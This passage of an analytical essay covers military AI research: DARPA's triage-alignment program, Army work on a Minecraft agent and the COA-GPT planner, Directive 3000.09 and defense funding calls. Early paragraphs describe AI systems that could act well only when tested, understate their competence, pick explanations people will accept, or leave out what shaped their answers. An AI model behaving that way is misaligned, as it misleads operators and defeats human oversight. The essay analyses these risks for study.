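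0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.1 = 0.604,

or about 60% of the time, slightly less than if the operator had ignored the reasons and accepted everything. (The 90% and 30% are invented.)

Barnes and colleagues describe Army-sponsored work by Wang and colleagues on a simulated robot that estimated its teammate's preferences, took them into account in its decisions and explained those decisions. People relied on the robot more appropriately when they understood why it made its decisions. But a robot that can model what its teammate believes could also use the model to choose the explanation the teammate is most likely to accept.

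A good track record would also help less. F-16 pilots came to trust the ground-collision system because it kept working, and a mechanism with no goals of its own would not work well only while people were watching. An AI system that can tell when people are testing it could behave well in tests and differently in use. People would then trust it most in the situations their evidence didn't cover. It could also understate its competence, which would defeat a program like CAML by leading people to trust the system too little.

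There is already evidence that models leave things out when they explain their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models questions along with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. This doesn't prove that the models meant to deceive anyone, but an operator who relies on the explanation is misled in much the same way.

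Defense research on trust seems to have been slow to take this up. A recent review of adaptive automation in aviation by USAARL, the Army's aeromedical laboratory, still recommends more transparency and better interfaces, which is sensible for the cockpit systems it covers. DARPA's SABER program, under way since 2025, has teams attack AI-equipped battlefield systems to find their weaknesses. Its purpose is to address enemy interference, but some of its methods might also expose a machine that misleads people without such interference.

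Operators would be safer with information that doesn't come from the machine they are judging. The alerts in the drone experiments and the second route in the RoboLeader study were both of this kind. An independent program that monitors the machine could also help, as long as the two don't share the same weaknesses. All of this takes time and attention, which the military hoped to save by using the machine.

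## Matching a trusted decision-maker: DARPA's In the Moment program

An operator with calibrated trust relies on a machine when it is right, but for some decisions nobody can say what is right. Two experienced medics may choose differently between the same two wounded soldiers without either clearly making a mistake. DARPA's In the Moment program, which began in 2022, studies whether people would let a machine make such decisions if it decided as someone they trust would. The program calls the closeness of this match "alignment", a term civilian researchers usually use more broadly.

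### Decisions without a right answer

DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the program's funding call, covers decisions made when time and supplies are short, values conflict, and trusted people often disagree. Developers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with ones that people agree on. These decisions have no agreed answers, so a commander can't rely on an error rate to decide whether to use the system.

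DARPA gives two examples of what the research might eventually make possible. In one, soldiers with little medical training use software modeled on a group of experienced medics to decide whom to treat first. In the other, the head of a combat hospital has software tuned to her judgment so that it can sort patients without her. The software would decide alone in both cases. DARPA excluded approaches that need a person to make or supervise the difficult decisions, whether in the program's tests or in actual use.

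DARPA also wanted a machine whose priorities people could change quickly, because military orders vary from one situation to the next. The maker of a self-driving car can decide in advance how much risk the car should take, since the rules of the road stay much the same from day to day.

In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), program manager Matt Turek defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. AI researchers often base trust on a system's error rate, while his program looks at human characteristics such as risk tolerance, rule following and values.

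### Measuring a person and scoring the match

Researchers first look for attributes, the characteristics that lead one expert to decide differently from another. DARPA gave this job to Raytheon BBN Technologies and Soar Technology (DARPA, 2023). BBN planned to interview medical professionals and first responders about how they make hard trade-offs, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *DARPA Taps RTX to Attune AI Decisions to Human Values*.

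The researchers then write scenarios in which a person's choice reveals an attribute, and have the trusted person answer them. DARPA allowed at most a few hundred questions per domain. The researchers compute a profile from the answers, and another team builds software that can make decisions according to that profile.

Suppose a hospital commander's answers give her 0.8 for merit focus (how far she favors patients who aren't to blame for what happened) and 0.2 for affiliation focus (how far she favors her own unit). All the numbers in this example are invented. A soldier from her unit has crashed a truck, and a civilian was hurt pulling people out of the wreck. Their injuries are equally serious. A language model scores each choice on both attributes, and the program calculates how far each choice is from her profile:

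distance = √((difference in merit)² + (difference in affiliation)²).

| Choice | Merit | Affiliation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the soldier first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Treat the civilian first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The machine treats the civilian first. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, in which the language model only assesses the options and a calculation determines the choice.

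To score the match, evaluators can give the machine new scenarios and compute a profile from its choices. If it gets 0.6 for merit and 0.3 for affiliation, it is 0.22 away from the commander. The largest possible distance is √2, or 1.41, so a simple match score would be 1 − 0.22/1.41 = 0.84. A machine that considered little besides injuries might get 0.1 on both attributes, for a match score of 0.50. A score of 0.50 doesn't mean the machine agrees with the commander half the time, and neither score measures how many patients lived. DARPA left the formula to the research teams, but wanted a score that ran from about 0 to 1 and predicted people's trust.

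Averaging a group could produce a profile that fits nobody. If half the medics strongly favor their own unit and half don't at all, a machine matched to the average resembles neither. DARPA therefore asked for a match with the largest cluster of similar people in the first phase of the program, and with one particular person in the second.

The main test is whether professionals would delegate decisions to the matched machine. In DARPA's suggested design, they compare decisions made by the matched machine, a baseline machine that has no information about the attributes, and an experienced human. They aren't told which is which. The target was for them to prefer the matched machine to the baseline 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second.

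### Steering language models

The company Kitware built some of the decision-making software. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) tested an early version on 62 triage scenarios that cognitive scientists had written for the purpose. Each scenario tests one of six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care (staying with a current patient), moral desert (favoring the more deserving patient) and utilitarianism. In one continuing care scenario, an ambulance crew has just loaded a wounded man when they learn that he is a robber, and that the clerk he shot is inside the store and equally badly hurt. The ambulance has room for only one patient. Driving off with the robber is rated high on continuing care, and unloading him to take the clerk is rated low.

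The simplest way to steer the model was to describe the attribute in its instructions and tell it to decide as someone high or low on that attribute would. Hu and colleagues also tried a weighted vote. They ran the model five times with the "high" instructions and five times with the "low" ones, then subtracted each option's votes under the opposite level from its votes under the target level. Suppose the target is "high", and option A gets 2 of 5 votes under "high" and none under "low", while B gets 3 and 5. A majority vote under "high" would pick B, but the weighted vote picks A, by 2 to −2, because changing the instructions from "low" to "high" moves the model toward A. This corrects for a model that leans toward B regardless of the instructions.

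The table gives the share of choices that fit the target, averaged over high and low targets.

| Model | No target | Instructions | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 50% | 48% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 69% | 83% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50% | 78% | 85% |

A model given no target scores 50% automatically, since any choice that matches "high" can't also match "low". Three of the four models could clearly be steered. Adding votes only under the desired instructions made no difference for the best model, so its gain came from the subtraction.

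The weighted vote also suits this test unusually well because, with two options, it nearly always gives opposite answers for high and low targets, and the correct answers in these scenarios are opposite too. Many real triage decisions have little to do with fairness or desert, and in those cases small random differences could determine the method's answer. Kitware has since added a step that predicts which attributes matter in a given situation.

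A profile also depends on how researchers label the choices. In another scenario, a medic and an inexperienced colleague have six casualties. They can treat everyone together, which gives all six a moderate chance of survival, or split them, which gives the medic's three a high chance and the colleague's three a low one. Hu and colleagues label the split as more risk-averse. If the chances are 90%, 50% and 10% (again invented), both choices save three patients on average, and the number of survivors varies less with the split, which fits that label. But a medic who treated everyone together because it seemed reckless to leave three people with a novice would be labelled a risk-taker. Llama 2 chose the split, with the explanation that treating everyone together would probably lower overall survival, a claim that isn't in the scenario.

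In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) ran newer models on the same scenarios with instructions but no weighted vote. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 74%, about the same as a Mistral model a tenth of its size, so larger models weren't clearly better. Kaleido, a model built to judge how far an action supports or opposes a value, scored highest at 83%. The dataset is too small to rank systems this close. The protocol focus attribute has only three scenarios, so one changed answer moves a model's score on it by 17 points.

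Adams and colleagues studied the harder problem of profiles with several attributes and levels between high and low. They adapted two public datasets, one of chatbot answers to moral questions from the forum AskReddit, and one of paired chatbot answers that people had rated for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Six moral values at seven levels each give 7⁶ = 117,649 possible profiles. Their scoring method, run on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, picked the answer closest to the profile 58.9% of the time on the moral questions and 68.4% on the paired answers. Describing the profile in the instructions gave 54.8% and 57.2%, and guessing would give about 50%. These are modest results if the goal is to reproduce a particular person's priorities in detail. Kitware (2025) also applied the scoring method to military triage.

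DARPA clearly influenced this work. It asked for software that could take on the attributes of trusted people, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge DARPA contracts in their paper. But DARPA didn't dictate the technique. In its call, it sketched a mathematical penalty that would balance the facts of a situation against the preferred attributes, and encouraged applicants to propose alternatives.

### Would medics delegate?

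The program's evaluation team tested the central idea on military medical staff, most of them combat medics. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports results for 64 people and four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, concern for one's own safety, and readiness to search for more casualties rather than stay with current ones. Each participant responded to scenarios, then saw decisions by machines that matched their profile closely, machines that matched it poorly, and a baseline machine.

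A closer match made participants more willing to delegate. Those who delegated chose the matched machine over the baseline in 85% of the forced choices, which equals DARPA's target for the second phase. Each additional unit on the match scale multiplied the odds of choosing the matched machine by 2.75.

The effect on trust was much weaker. The correlation between match and trust rating was 0.22 when the machines matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several, so the match accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA's preliminary targets, on a related measure of agreement, were 0.3 and then 0.5. People seem able to strongly prefer one of two machines while their trust in either depends mostly on other things.

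A medic who is forced to choose between two machines also might not be willing to leave patients to either of them. DARPA's design included a human decision-maker for comparison, but McVay and colleagues don't report how often participants preferred the machine to a person. They do report that the profiles predicted what people did in a more realistic virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. This is good evidence that the attributes describe real differences between medics.

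British researchers repeated the approach with military medics in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), from the UK defense laboratory Dstl, describes the trial but does not yet give results. Participants reviewed the decisions of a simulated lead medic who either shared their priorities or did not, and learned only afterward that the medic was an AI. Hiding this keeps participants' opinions about AI from affecting their answers. But medics in the field would know they were delegating to a machine, and might demand more from it than from a like-minded colleague.

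### Whose judgment counts

Civilian researchers often take alignment to mean doing what a user intends. The robot in the Berkeley group's cooperative game keeps learning that intent as it acts, whereas a machine from DARPA's program gets its profile beforehand and then can't ask anyone. It also serves someone other than the people its decisions affect most. A chatbot's user can rephrase a request or ignore a bad answer, but a wounded soldier didn't choose the commander's profile and can't correct it.

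RLHF usually combines many people's preferences into one reward function. Hu and colleagues instead want a model that can follow different people's values in different situations. Adams and colleagues found that reward models trained on general preferences did about as well as random choice across the range of profiles, because they favored answers that scored high on nearly everything. That tendency is reasonable for a chatbot, but it makes the models useless for imitating a medic who puts little weight on a value such as loyalty.

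The program's aim is closer to pluralistic alignment, a field that tries to make AI reflect the diversity of people's values. But many researchers in that field want systems to represent people whose values are left out by averaging, while DARPA wanted to represent people the military already trusts. The same software can do either, and choosing whose profile to use is still a political decision.

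DARPA's researchers drew heavily on other people's work. Hu and colleagues used openly available language models and took the idea of repeated voting from earlier work on reasoning. They cite studies that steered models toward the opinions of demographic groups as closely related work. Adams and colleagues base their definition of a steerable model on a 2024 roadmap for pluralistic alignment by Sorensen and colleagues.

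Some of the cited papers that look like outside sources may come from the program itself, so the citations don't prove that the ideas had civilian funding. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* counts 60 publications from the program by the company and its university collaborators, and describes them as pioneering work in pluralistic alignment.

There is less evidence so far of borrowing in the other direction. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which aims to make language models more principled decision-makers, uses the program's attributes for military triage. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses a similar problem in ordinary medicine. It shows models other experts' decisions as a guide, then tests the models on which patients should be seen a day earlier.

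### Copying a flawed judgment

A system that matches a medic's decisions perfectly will also reproduce her prejudices. Ravichandran and colleagues give an example in which a car hits a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The baseline model treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. When moral desert is set to high, the model treats the other person first, on the grounds of "moral merit". That choice would meet the program's goal of matching the decision-maker even if the thief died while waiting.

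Affiliation focus is even more troubling. Bobier and Hurst (2024), in *Battlefield Triage*, argue that outside the military, treating someone according to nationality or other non-medical considerations is clearly unethical. They regard battlefield triage as a moral tragedy, in which no choice is free of blame. If they are right, a machine that copies a medic's preference for her own unit makes a blameworthy choice more consistently than she would.

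DARPA's answer is partly that the people to be copied are carefully chosen and already make such decisions. It also wanted attributes that people can understand, so that a commander can see a machine's priorities before using it. This is an advantage over a system whose values nobody can read. A hospital, for example, could notice a high score for affiliation and set it to zero. But someone would then have to decide which preferences are acceptable, and DARPA had hoped to avoid that question by copying a trusted person.

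*Position* (2026), which argues for AI that mirrors human reasoning, suggests another standard. Its survey on allocating kidneys describes an AI that a person can modify and that reasons as the person would want to "if you had sufficient time and information". This standard would preserve a medic's considered values but not the mistakes she makes because she is tired or rushed. It would be harder to measure, though, because researchers can record what she chose but not what she would have chosen with more time to think.

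Shared priorities also don't guarantee competence. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate depends on a machine's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and the actions it can take. As an invented example, suppose one machine shares all of a medic's priorities but misjudges injuries in 20% of cases, while another has different priorities in 10% of cases and misjudges injuries in 2%. The medic should probably prefer the second, but a test of priorities alone would favor the first. DARPA set this problem aside by giving the software a description of each scenario in a form it could read directly. McVay and colleagues describe their aim as "AI beyond competence", which makes sense only if someone else has already shown that the software is competent.

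### Responsibility and use beyond medicine

DARPA expects that the head of a combat hospital would be held responsible for an autonomous system's decisions there, and gives this as a reason for the system to match her closely. Yet she would not make or supervise those decisions. Her only oversight would be to answer questions beforehand and decide whether to switch the system on. A match based on a few hundred questions may fail in a situation that none of them covered, and she would find out only afterward.

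DARPA planned for some of this by setting aside a separate part of the program for experts on policy, law and ethics, who were to advise the other teams and draft a model for certifying triage software. Certification could keep an untested system out of a hospital, but it wouldn't settle who is responsible for a death. The researchers also describe more limited uses. McVay and colleagues list emergency backup and support for a patient's advocate, and Kitware writes of AI that assists human decision-makers. These uses would be easier to defend than a machine that decides alone, which is what the program set out to test.

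Nothing in the method is specific to medicine. A score for risk aversion could describe an officer who orders an attack as well as a medic. When DARPA (2022) announced the program, it gave the example of two military leaders who make different tactical decisions in the same situation. Turek told Drexel University that triage lets researchers study core issues of trust and delegation. DARPA asked for theories that would apply to other defense work, and left the subject of a possible third phase to whichever government partner might adopt the technology. Kitware is already extending its software to cyber defense, where decision-makers must balance keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running.

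Hu and colleagues acknowledge that "malevolent actors" could use similar methods to do harm, and call for research on how to prevent this. They say they keep a record of design decisions under an established ethics framework. Adams and colleagues repeat the warning in almost the same words. Neither paper discusses how DARPA might use the method outside medicine. DARPA defends the program as basic research, and it barred teams from building the applications it gave as examples. It also encouraged them to release their software openly, which lets critics inspect it but gives DARPA little control over who uses it.

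## From a Minecraft competition to battle planning: the Army Research Laboratory

In 2021 a team led by Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army Research Laboratory won a Minecraft competition run by alignment researchers at Berkeley. By 2024 the two had built a program in which a language model drafts battle plans and a commander corrects them in ordinary English. Both men had worked on the Cycle-of-Learning, and Waytowich had also helped develop Deep TAMER. Because the same people worked on both civilian and military projects and published their work, readers can trace what carried over between the two kinds of project.

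### Tasks that nobody can score

BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) asked entrants to build agents for four tasks in Minecraft: find a cave and stop inside it; build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it; build a pen beside a village house and put two animals of the same kind in it; and build a house that suited the village without damaging the village. Although a program could check some of the requirements, such as the number of animals in a pen, nobody has a formula for whether a waterfall is beautiful. The organizers therefore supplied a short description of each task but no reward function, and people judged the agents by comparing videos of them.

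Entrants received 40 to 80 recordings of people attempting each task, not all of them successful. They could train their agents for four days in total and collect up to 10 more hours of human feedback. Standard reinforcement learning wouldn't work because there was no reward. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022) report in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* that imitation didn't solve the problem either, because there were too few good recordings for behavioral cloning and a more elaborate kind of imitation needed more computing time than the rules allowed.

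The Army laboratory sponsored the team's work, but the alignment researchers chose the problem.

### Partly learned, partly written by hand

The team's agent learned from people how to recognize its surroundings and how to move around, and a designer wrote the rest by hand.

To teach recognition, the team labeled 81,888 images from the recordings with descriptions such as "has cave", "has open space" and "animals inside pen". A neural network modeled on Deep TAMER's then learned to assign the labels. More than half of the labels (54.5%) were "none", and only 0.8% were "animals inside pen", so a network could have done well by ignoring the rare cases. The program therefore chose which label to train on next with a weight of

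1 − (the label's share of all labels).

That gives 0.455 for "none" and 0.992 for "animals inside pen". The network trained on the rare label about twice as often as the common one, although the rare label had 67 times fewer examples.

The agent needed to remember where it had seen animals, but the rules also kept it from reading its location from the game. The team estimated its position from the agent's key presses. A player walks 4.317 meters per second and the game runs at 20 frames per second, so each frame of walking adds about 0.216 meters. After 100 frames of walking north, the map shows the agent 21.6 meters further north, even if it spent half the time pushing against a tree. The team couldn't reliably detect such cases, so the map gradually became less accurate.

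The agent learned to move by copying the recordings through behavioral cloning. Hand-written rules determined what it should do at each moment. In the animal task, the agent wandered until the network recognized flat ground, built a pen by a fixed sequence of actions, went back to where the map showed animals, and tried to lure them to the pen with food. Another rule made it leave the water whenever it was swimming.

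The winning entry in a competition on learning from human feedback used most of that feedback to label pictures. Nobody told the agent whether the house it had built was good. This was a sensible use of 10 hours of people's time, but the person who wrote the rules still had to know what people want from a house, which was the hardest part.

### Seven judges and 268 comparisons

The team won first place and the award for the most human-like agent. It then ran its own evaluation, in which seven people made 268 comparisons, or about 67 per task. For each comparison, they watched two videos of the same task and decided which agent did it better, which was faster and which behaved more like a human. The team used TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, to score the agents from these answers.

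| Average rating | Pure imitation | Hand-built navigation | Hybrid | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best at the task | 20.3 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 32.6 |
| Fastest | 19.4 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Most human-like | 20.1 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 36.4 |

With TrueSkill's default settings, and ignoring ties, the chance that A beats B is roughly

Φ((A's rating − B's rating) / 6.3),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. On the first question, the hybrid would beat pure imitation about 80% of the time and lose to a person about 87% of the time.

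The agent that learned to navigate from recordings of people would beat the version with hand-built navigation only about 58% of the time, and a gap that small could be due to chance. The hand-built version was the same agent, with the same image network, except that it moved around at random. It got the higher rating on the house task, 25.8 against 23.8. The evaluation therefore gives good evidence for combining hand-written rules with learning, but little evidence that learning to navigate from people helped.

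The agent trained only to copy people also looked the least human. Goecks and colleagues think this is because it lacked the rule for escaping water and getting past other obstacles. Pomerleau's van had much the same problem, and he also fixed it without adding more human demonstrations.

On the waterfall task, the hybrid beat the people on all three questions, but the result is less impressive than it sounds. The human videos came from the organizers' recordings, and people lost points for speed because they took time to look for a good spot.

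Goecks and Waytowich took part in the competition again in 2022.

### Feedback from a whole headquarters

The laboratory was also interested in military uses of human feedback. In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), including Goecks and Waytowich, propose using it in command and control, the work of deciding what forces should do, giving the orders and adjusting them as things change. They expect commanders to have less time for these decisions in future wars and consider the Army's current planning process slow because its steps are done in sequence.

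They list instructions, demonstrations, corrections, ratings and comparisons as ways for officers to guide a planning system. They borrow from civilian work, citing the 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind for comparisons and OpenAI's account of ChatGPT for learning from ranked answers.

Most of the paper is about why these methods aren't ready for a headquarters. They usually learn from one person, or treat feedback from many people as if it came from one. If nine officers preferred a route and a tenth knew that a bridge on it was closed, for example, a system that followed the majority would choose that route. Madison and colleagues therefore want methods that can recognize critical information from a minority, give weight to expertise, and cope when people disagree or become unavailable. Officers at different levels would also need to give feedback on different parts of a plan, but existing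 methods mostly handle two levels and take feedback at only one.

The time available for planning also varies. Army doctrine tells commanders to use a third of the time before an operation for their own planning and leave the rest to their subordinates, so a commander with nine hours has three to plan. The researchers want software that adapts to such limits. It might ask for detailed feedback when there is plenty of time, but only ask someone to pick from a few finished plans when there is little.

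They also want officers to have calibrated trust in the software, and they suggest that people check incoming data for deception, among other roles. They expected small applications to become more common within five years, or by 2029, and advanced ones by 2040.

### A language model that drafts plans

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) presents a first version of such a planner. A "course of action", or COA, is one possible plan for a mission. The user describes the objective, the terrain and the forces on both sides. The program adds excerpts from military doctrine and sends everything to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model then available to the public. Within seconds the model returns several plans, each with a name, a rationale and one order for every friendly unit. The user picks a plan, asks for changes in writing, and approves the result.

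Unlike TAMER or DAgger, this method involves no training. A correction changes the plan under discussion but not the model's weights, so it won't carry over to the next mission unless someone adds it to the instructions. The advantage is that the program can handle new terrain or different forces without retraining.

The researchers tested it in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and take an objective held by 17 enemy units. A side earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its units that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed. They compared it with published results from earlier AI agents and 15 games played by a human expert. Some of the same researchers had built the best of the earlier agents, which started from one human demonstration and then practiced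 in 112,000 simulated battles.

Without any feedback, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the earlier agents. A version that also received a picture of the battlefield did only about as well as those agents. Feedback raised the scores and made them more consistent, and the best version scored 3.4% below the human expert.

This result is tentative for several reasons. Each version of the program wrote only five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. Since the game hardly varies from run to run, each version's 50 runs are closer to five independent tests. The enemy held fixed positions and patrolled a fixed route. No commander gave feedback. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers instead wrote two corrections in advance and applied them to every plan, one assigning the aircraft and the other redistributing most of the remaining units. The model followed both, so it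 can carry out clear instructions from someone who knows the scenario, but the experiment didn't test whether officers would spot what was wrong with a plan.

The score also obscures a serious weakness in COA-GPT, which lost more of its own units than the earlier agents did. The human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. A plan that gets one more unit across a bridge and then loses it scores the same as a plan that leaves the unit where it was, so a plan can score close to the expert's and still lose noticeably more units. The score does not include civilians either.

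The program is impressively fast compared with 112,000 practice battles, but the paper doesn't compare its speed with that of a human planning staff, which it would replace or assist. The paper also doesn't report that any unit had used the program.

### What crossed the line

The Army team got recordings, starter code, well-chosen tasks and a public test of its methods from BASALT. It released its code and reported frankly which approaches had failed. The hand-written parts are of little use outside Minecraft. The more useful lesson for civilian researchers is probably that, when there are few recordings, knowledge of a task can help more than imitation.

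The competition's influence is harder to find in COA-GPT. The planner uses no image labels and no imitation, and its paper cites neither the competition nor the team's entry. The researchers carried over an interest in tasks that people describe in words and correct as they go. But the planner mainly needed a capable language model, which OpenAI had built for other reasons, and the Army would very likely have tried something similar without BASALT.

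Another project by the same two researchers, DisasterResponseGPT, more closely resembles COA-GPT. Presented in 2023, it put disaster response guidelines in a language model's instructions and let people revise the plans the model wrote. COA-GPT does the same with military doctrine. Adapting the civilian approach for military use took little more than a different set of documents. The COA-GPT paper includes the model's instructions, so anyone could adapt them for civilian use.

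Alignment research is hard to confine to civilian uses because a method for getting a machine to do what its user intends works for any user. Goecks and Waytowich, for example, describe their goal as plans aligned with the commander's intent. Publishing such work helps both relief agencies and armies, including foreign armies.

Companies that supply language models can still set conditions or refuse to sell, but they will find it harder to sell with restrictions. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes how Anthropic refused contract changes in early 2026 that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the article calls unprecedented coercive actions. That June, a presidential memorandum told agencies to end contracts with AI companies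 that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

### Control and speed

COA-GPT can be defended as a form of oversight because the commander sees a readable plan, can change it in plain language, and has to approve it. That is an advantage over an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which may steer every unit from moment to moment without giving anyone a plan to read.

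But approval takes time, and the software is meant to save time. Goecks and Waytowich want commanders to decide faster than their opponents. People would have more control than they do now if they spent the saved hours examining plans, but if both sides use those hours to act sooner, the commander has less time to find the faults in a better-looking plan. Each COA-GPT plan in the test contained 16 orders, so an officer with four minutes to compare three plans would have five seconds for each order.

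The heavier losses could make this worse. Goecks and Waytowich suspect they happened because each unit got a single order at the start and then couldn't adjust. The obvious remedy is to let the model issue new orders during the battle, and the paper presents rapid updating as one of the program's main strengths. But someone would then have to approve a new plan every few minutes, or even every few seconds, so the easiest way to reduce losses in the simulation might be to reduce or drop human approval.

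Two details of the design also weaken the commander's review. The program's instructions require the model to explain why each plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable, so even a bad plan will come with a favorable explanation. Research on trust suggests that people with little other information tend to accept such explanations. The program also runs its simulations after the commander approves the final plan, although simulated losses would be most useful before approval.

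One argument for the software is that a staff without it, facing the same enemy and deadline, might have time to consider only one plan. A tired staff also makes mistakes. To test whether the software improves human judgment under time pressure, researchers could plant errors in some plans, vary how long officers have to review them, and count how many errors the officers catch. Neither Army paper reports such a test.

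### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on human judgment is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. The version in force when both Army papers appeared, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic testing, and the military must establish training and procedures for using them. According to the department's own summary, people who authorize or operate the weapons must also use appropriate care.

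The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible because no single level of judgment suits every situation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that the standard doesn't require an operator to be in constant control of a weapon. The flexibility is practical, since a person has less time to decide when a system shoots down incoming missiles than when it attacks a building. But it also makes violations hard to prove. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the 2012 wording when it could have clarified it.

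A planning program may not come under the directive, because the rules exclude autonomous systems that aren't weapons. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fit. Yet a plan can influence who gets attacked as much as a weapon's software does. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected. If a language model matches every unit to a target and a commander approves the whole plan after a quick look, a person has formally selected the targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the entire chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system, which could bring such a planner under the rules.

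The directive's wording may already have changed. The presidential memorandum, signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update it and required yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent attacks on US troops caused by autonomous weapons or by targeting recommendations, so at least one lawmaker wanted it to cover software that only advises.

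Clearer rules would help only if projects followed them. In an October report by a congressional watchdog, officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow its AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

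## What funding calls asked for, and the dispute over taking the money

A defense agency can influence research when it writes a funding call, well before anyone is building or using a system, which is when official guidelines matter most. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied a collection of 7,187 Defense Department funding documents from 2007 to 2023. They argue that calls for basic research commit university scientists to a military agenda, while the word "basic" lets those scientists avoid the moral questions that weapons work would raise.

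### How they chose what to read

Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 calls from the US government's public grants website and kept the 9,292 that came from the Defense Department. They then dropped every file that wasn't a PDF, since most of the others held budgets, worksheets or templates.

They used three software tools to explore what was left. A search tool let them look up words, dates and agencies. A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, such as the year, which showed which programs the Pentagon regularly reissues. A topic model, which finds words that tend to occur together, sorted passages into 40 themes.

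They read far fewer documents closely. They picked three recurring series of basic research calls: the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, and the Minerva Research Initiative, which funds social science. They also searched DARPA's calls for "AI", got 101 results, and read a selection.

The collection contains 7,187 funding calls, of which Widder and colleagues read a sample. They call their readings indicative and don't count how often any pattern occurs, so a striking phrase could be typical or rare. The collection may also be missing some of the research closest to weapons, because agencies buy much of it through contracts, which they advertise on a separate website.

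### "One small problem"

Widder and colleagues noticed that officials often praise a method, name a flaw that keeps it from working in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix the flaw. They call this the "one small problem" caveat. In a 2011 MURI call, for example, officials complained that game theory describes "emotionless geniuses" rather than average people with emotions. In 2021, officials praised reinforcement learning for its "dramatic success" at games like chess and Go but doubted whether it would work on practical problems. DARPA's Explainable AI program, which paid for ways to make accurate neural networks less opaque, had a similar rationale.

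The pattern helps justify new spending, but civilian funders write similarly. A cancer charity might praise a drug, point out that it stops working after a year, and pay for research on why. Widder and colleagues didn't compare defense calls with civilian ones, so they can't show that the pattern is specific to defense funding. The flaws that defense calls single out are better evidence that the funding steers research, because the conditions officials consider realistic are often battlefield conditions.

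The history of deep learning (the use of large neural networks) suggests that officials also followed researchers. A 2018 MURI call described deep learning's "crippling fragility", and several calls barred applicants from using it. By 2024 the faculty fellowship call was promoting AI in its sections on applied mathematics, neuroscience and materials science, although the military had few public successes with AI that could explain the change. In Widder and colleagues' examples, new techniques entered the calls shortly after they became prominent in universities. In one Minerva call, officials replaced "belief formation" with "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm. If interactive learning developed the same way, a call that mentions a method is weak evidence that the idea came from the agency.

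Agencies also changed the direction of existing work. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience section asked for links between brains and machines to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years it asked for links between soldiers and AI systems.

In 2010, DARPA called for a "smart camera" that would learn to recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, from a few labeled examples and with very little supervision. In 2022, it instead called for a system for analyzing images and video that would learn new concepts by working with a human analyst. Widder and colleagues read this change as a possible admission that the earlier hope of doing without the analyst had been too ambitious.

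### Who enlists whom

Widder and colleagues describe the relationship between researchers and the military as "mutual enlistment". The techniques researchers promise influence what the military thinks it can have, and the money the military offers influences which problems researchers work on. The faculty fellowship call, for instance, invites "ambitious 'blue sky' research" in bold type, but the work must relate to long-term national security needs. The program also aims to train students "for the defense workforce". An Army call for historically Black colleges gives helping to aim artillery as a possible use of research on laser sensing.

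Carnegie Mellon, where ALVINN and DAgger originated, got 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, according to figures from 2023. Its computer scientists have distinguished weapons research from other military research, but they classified Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university hadn't put any weapons on it.

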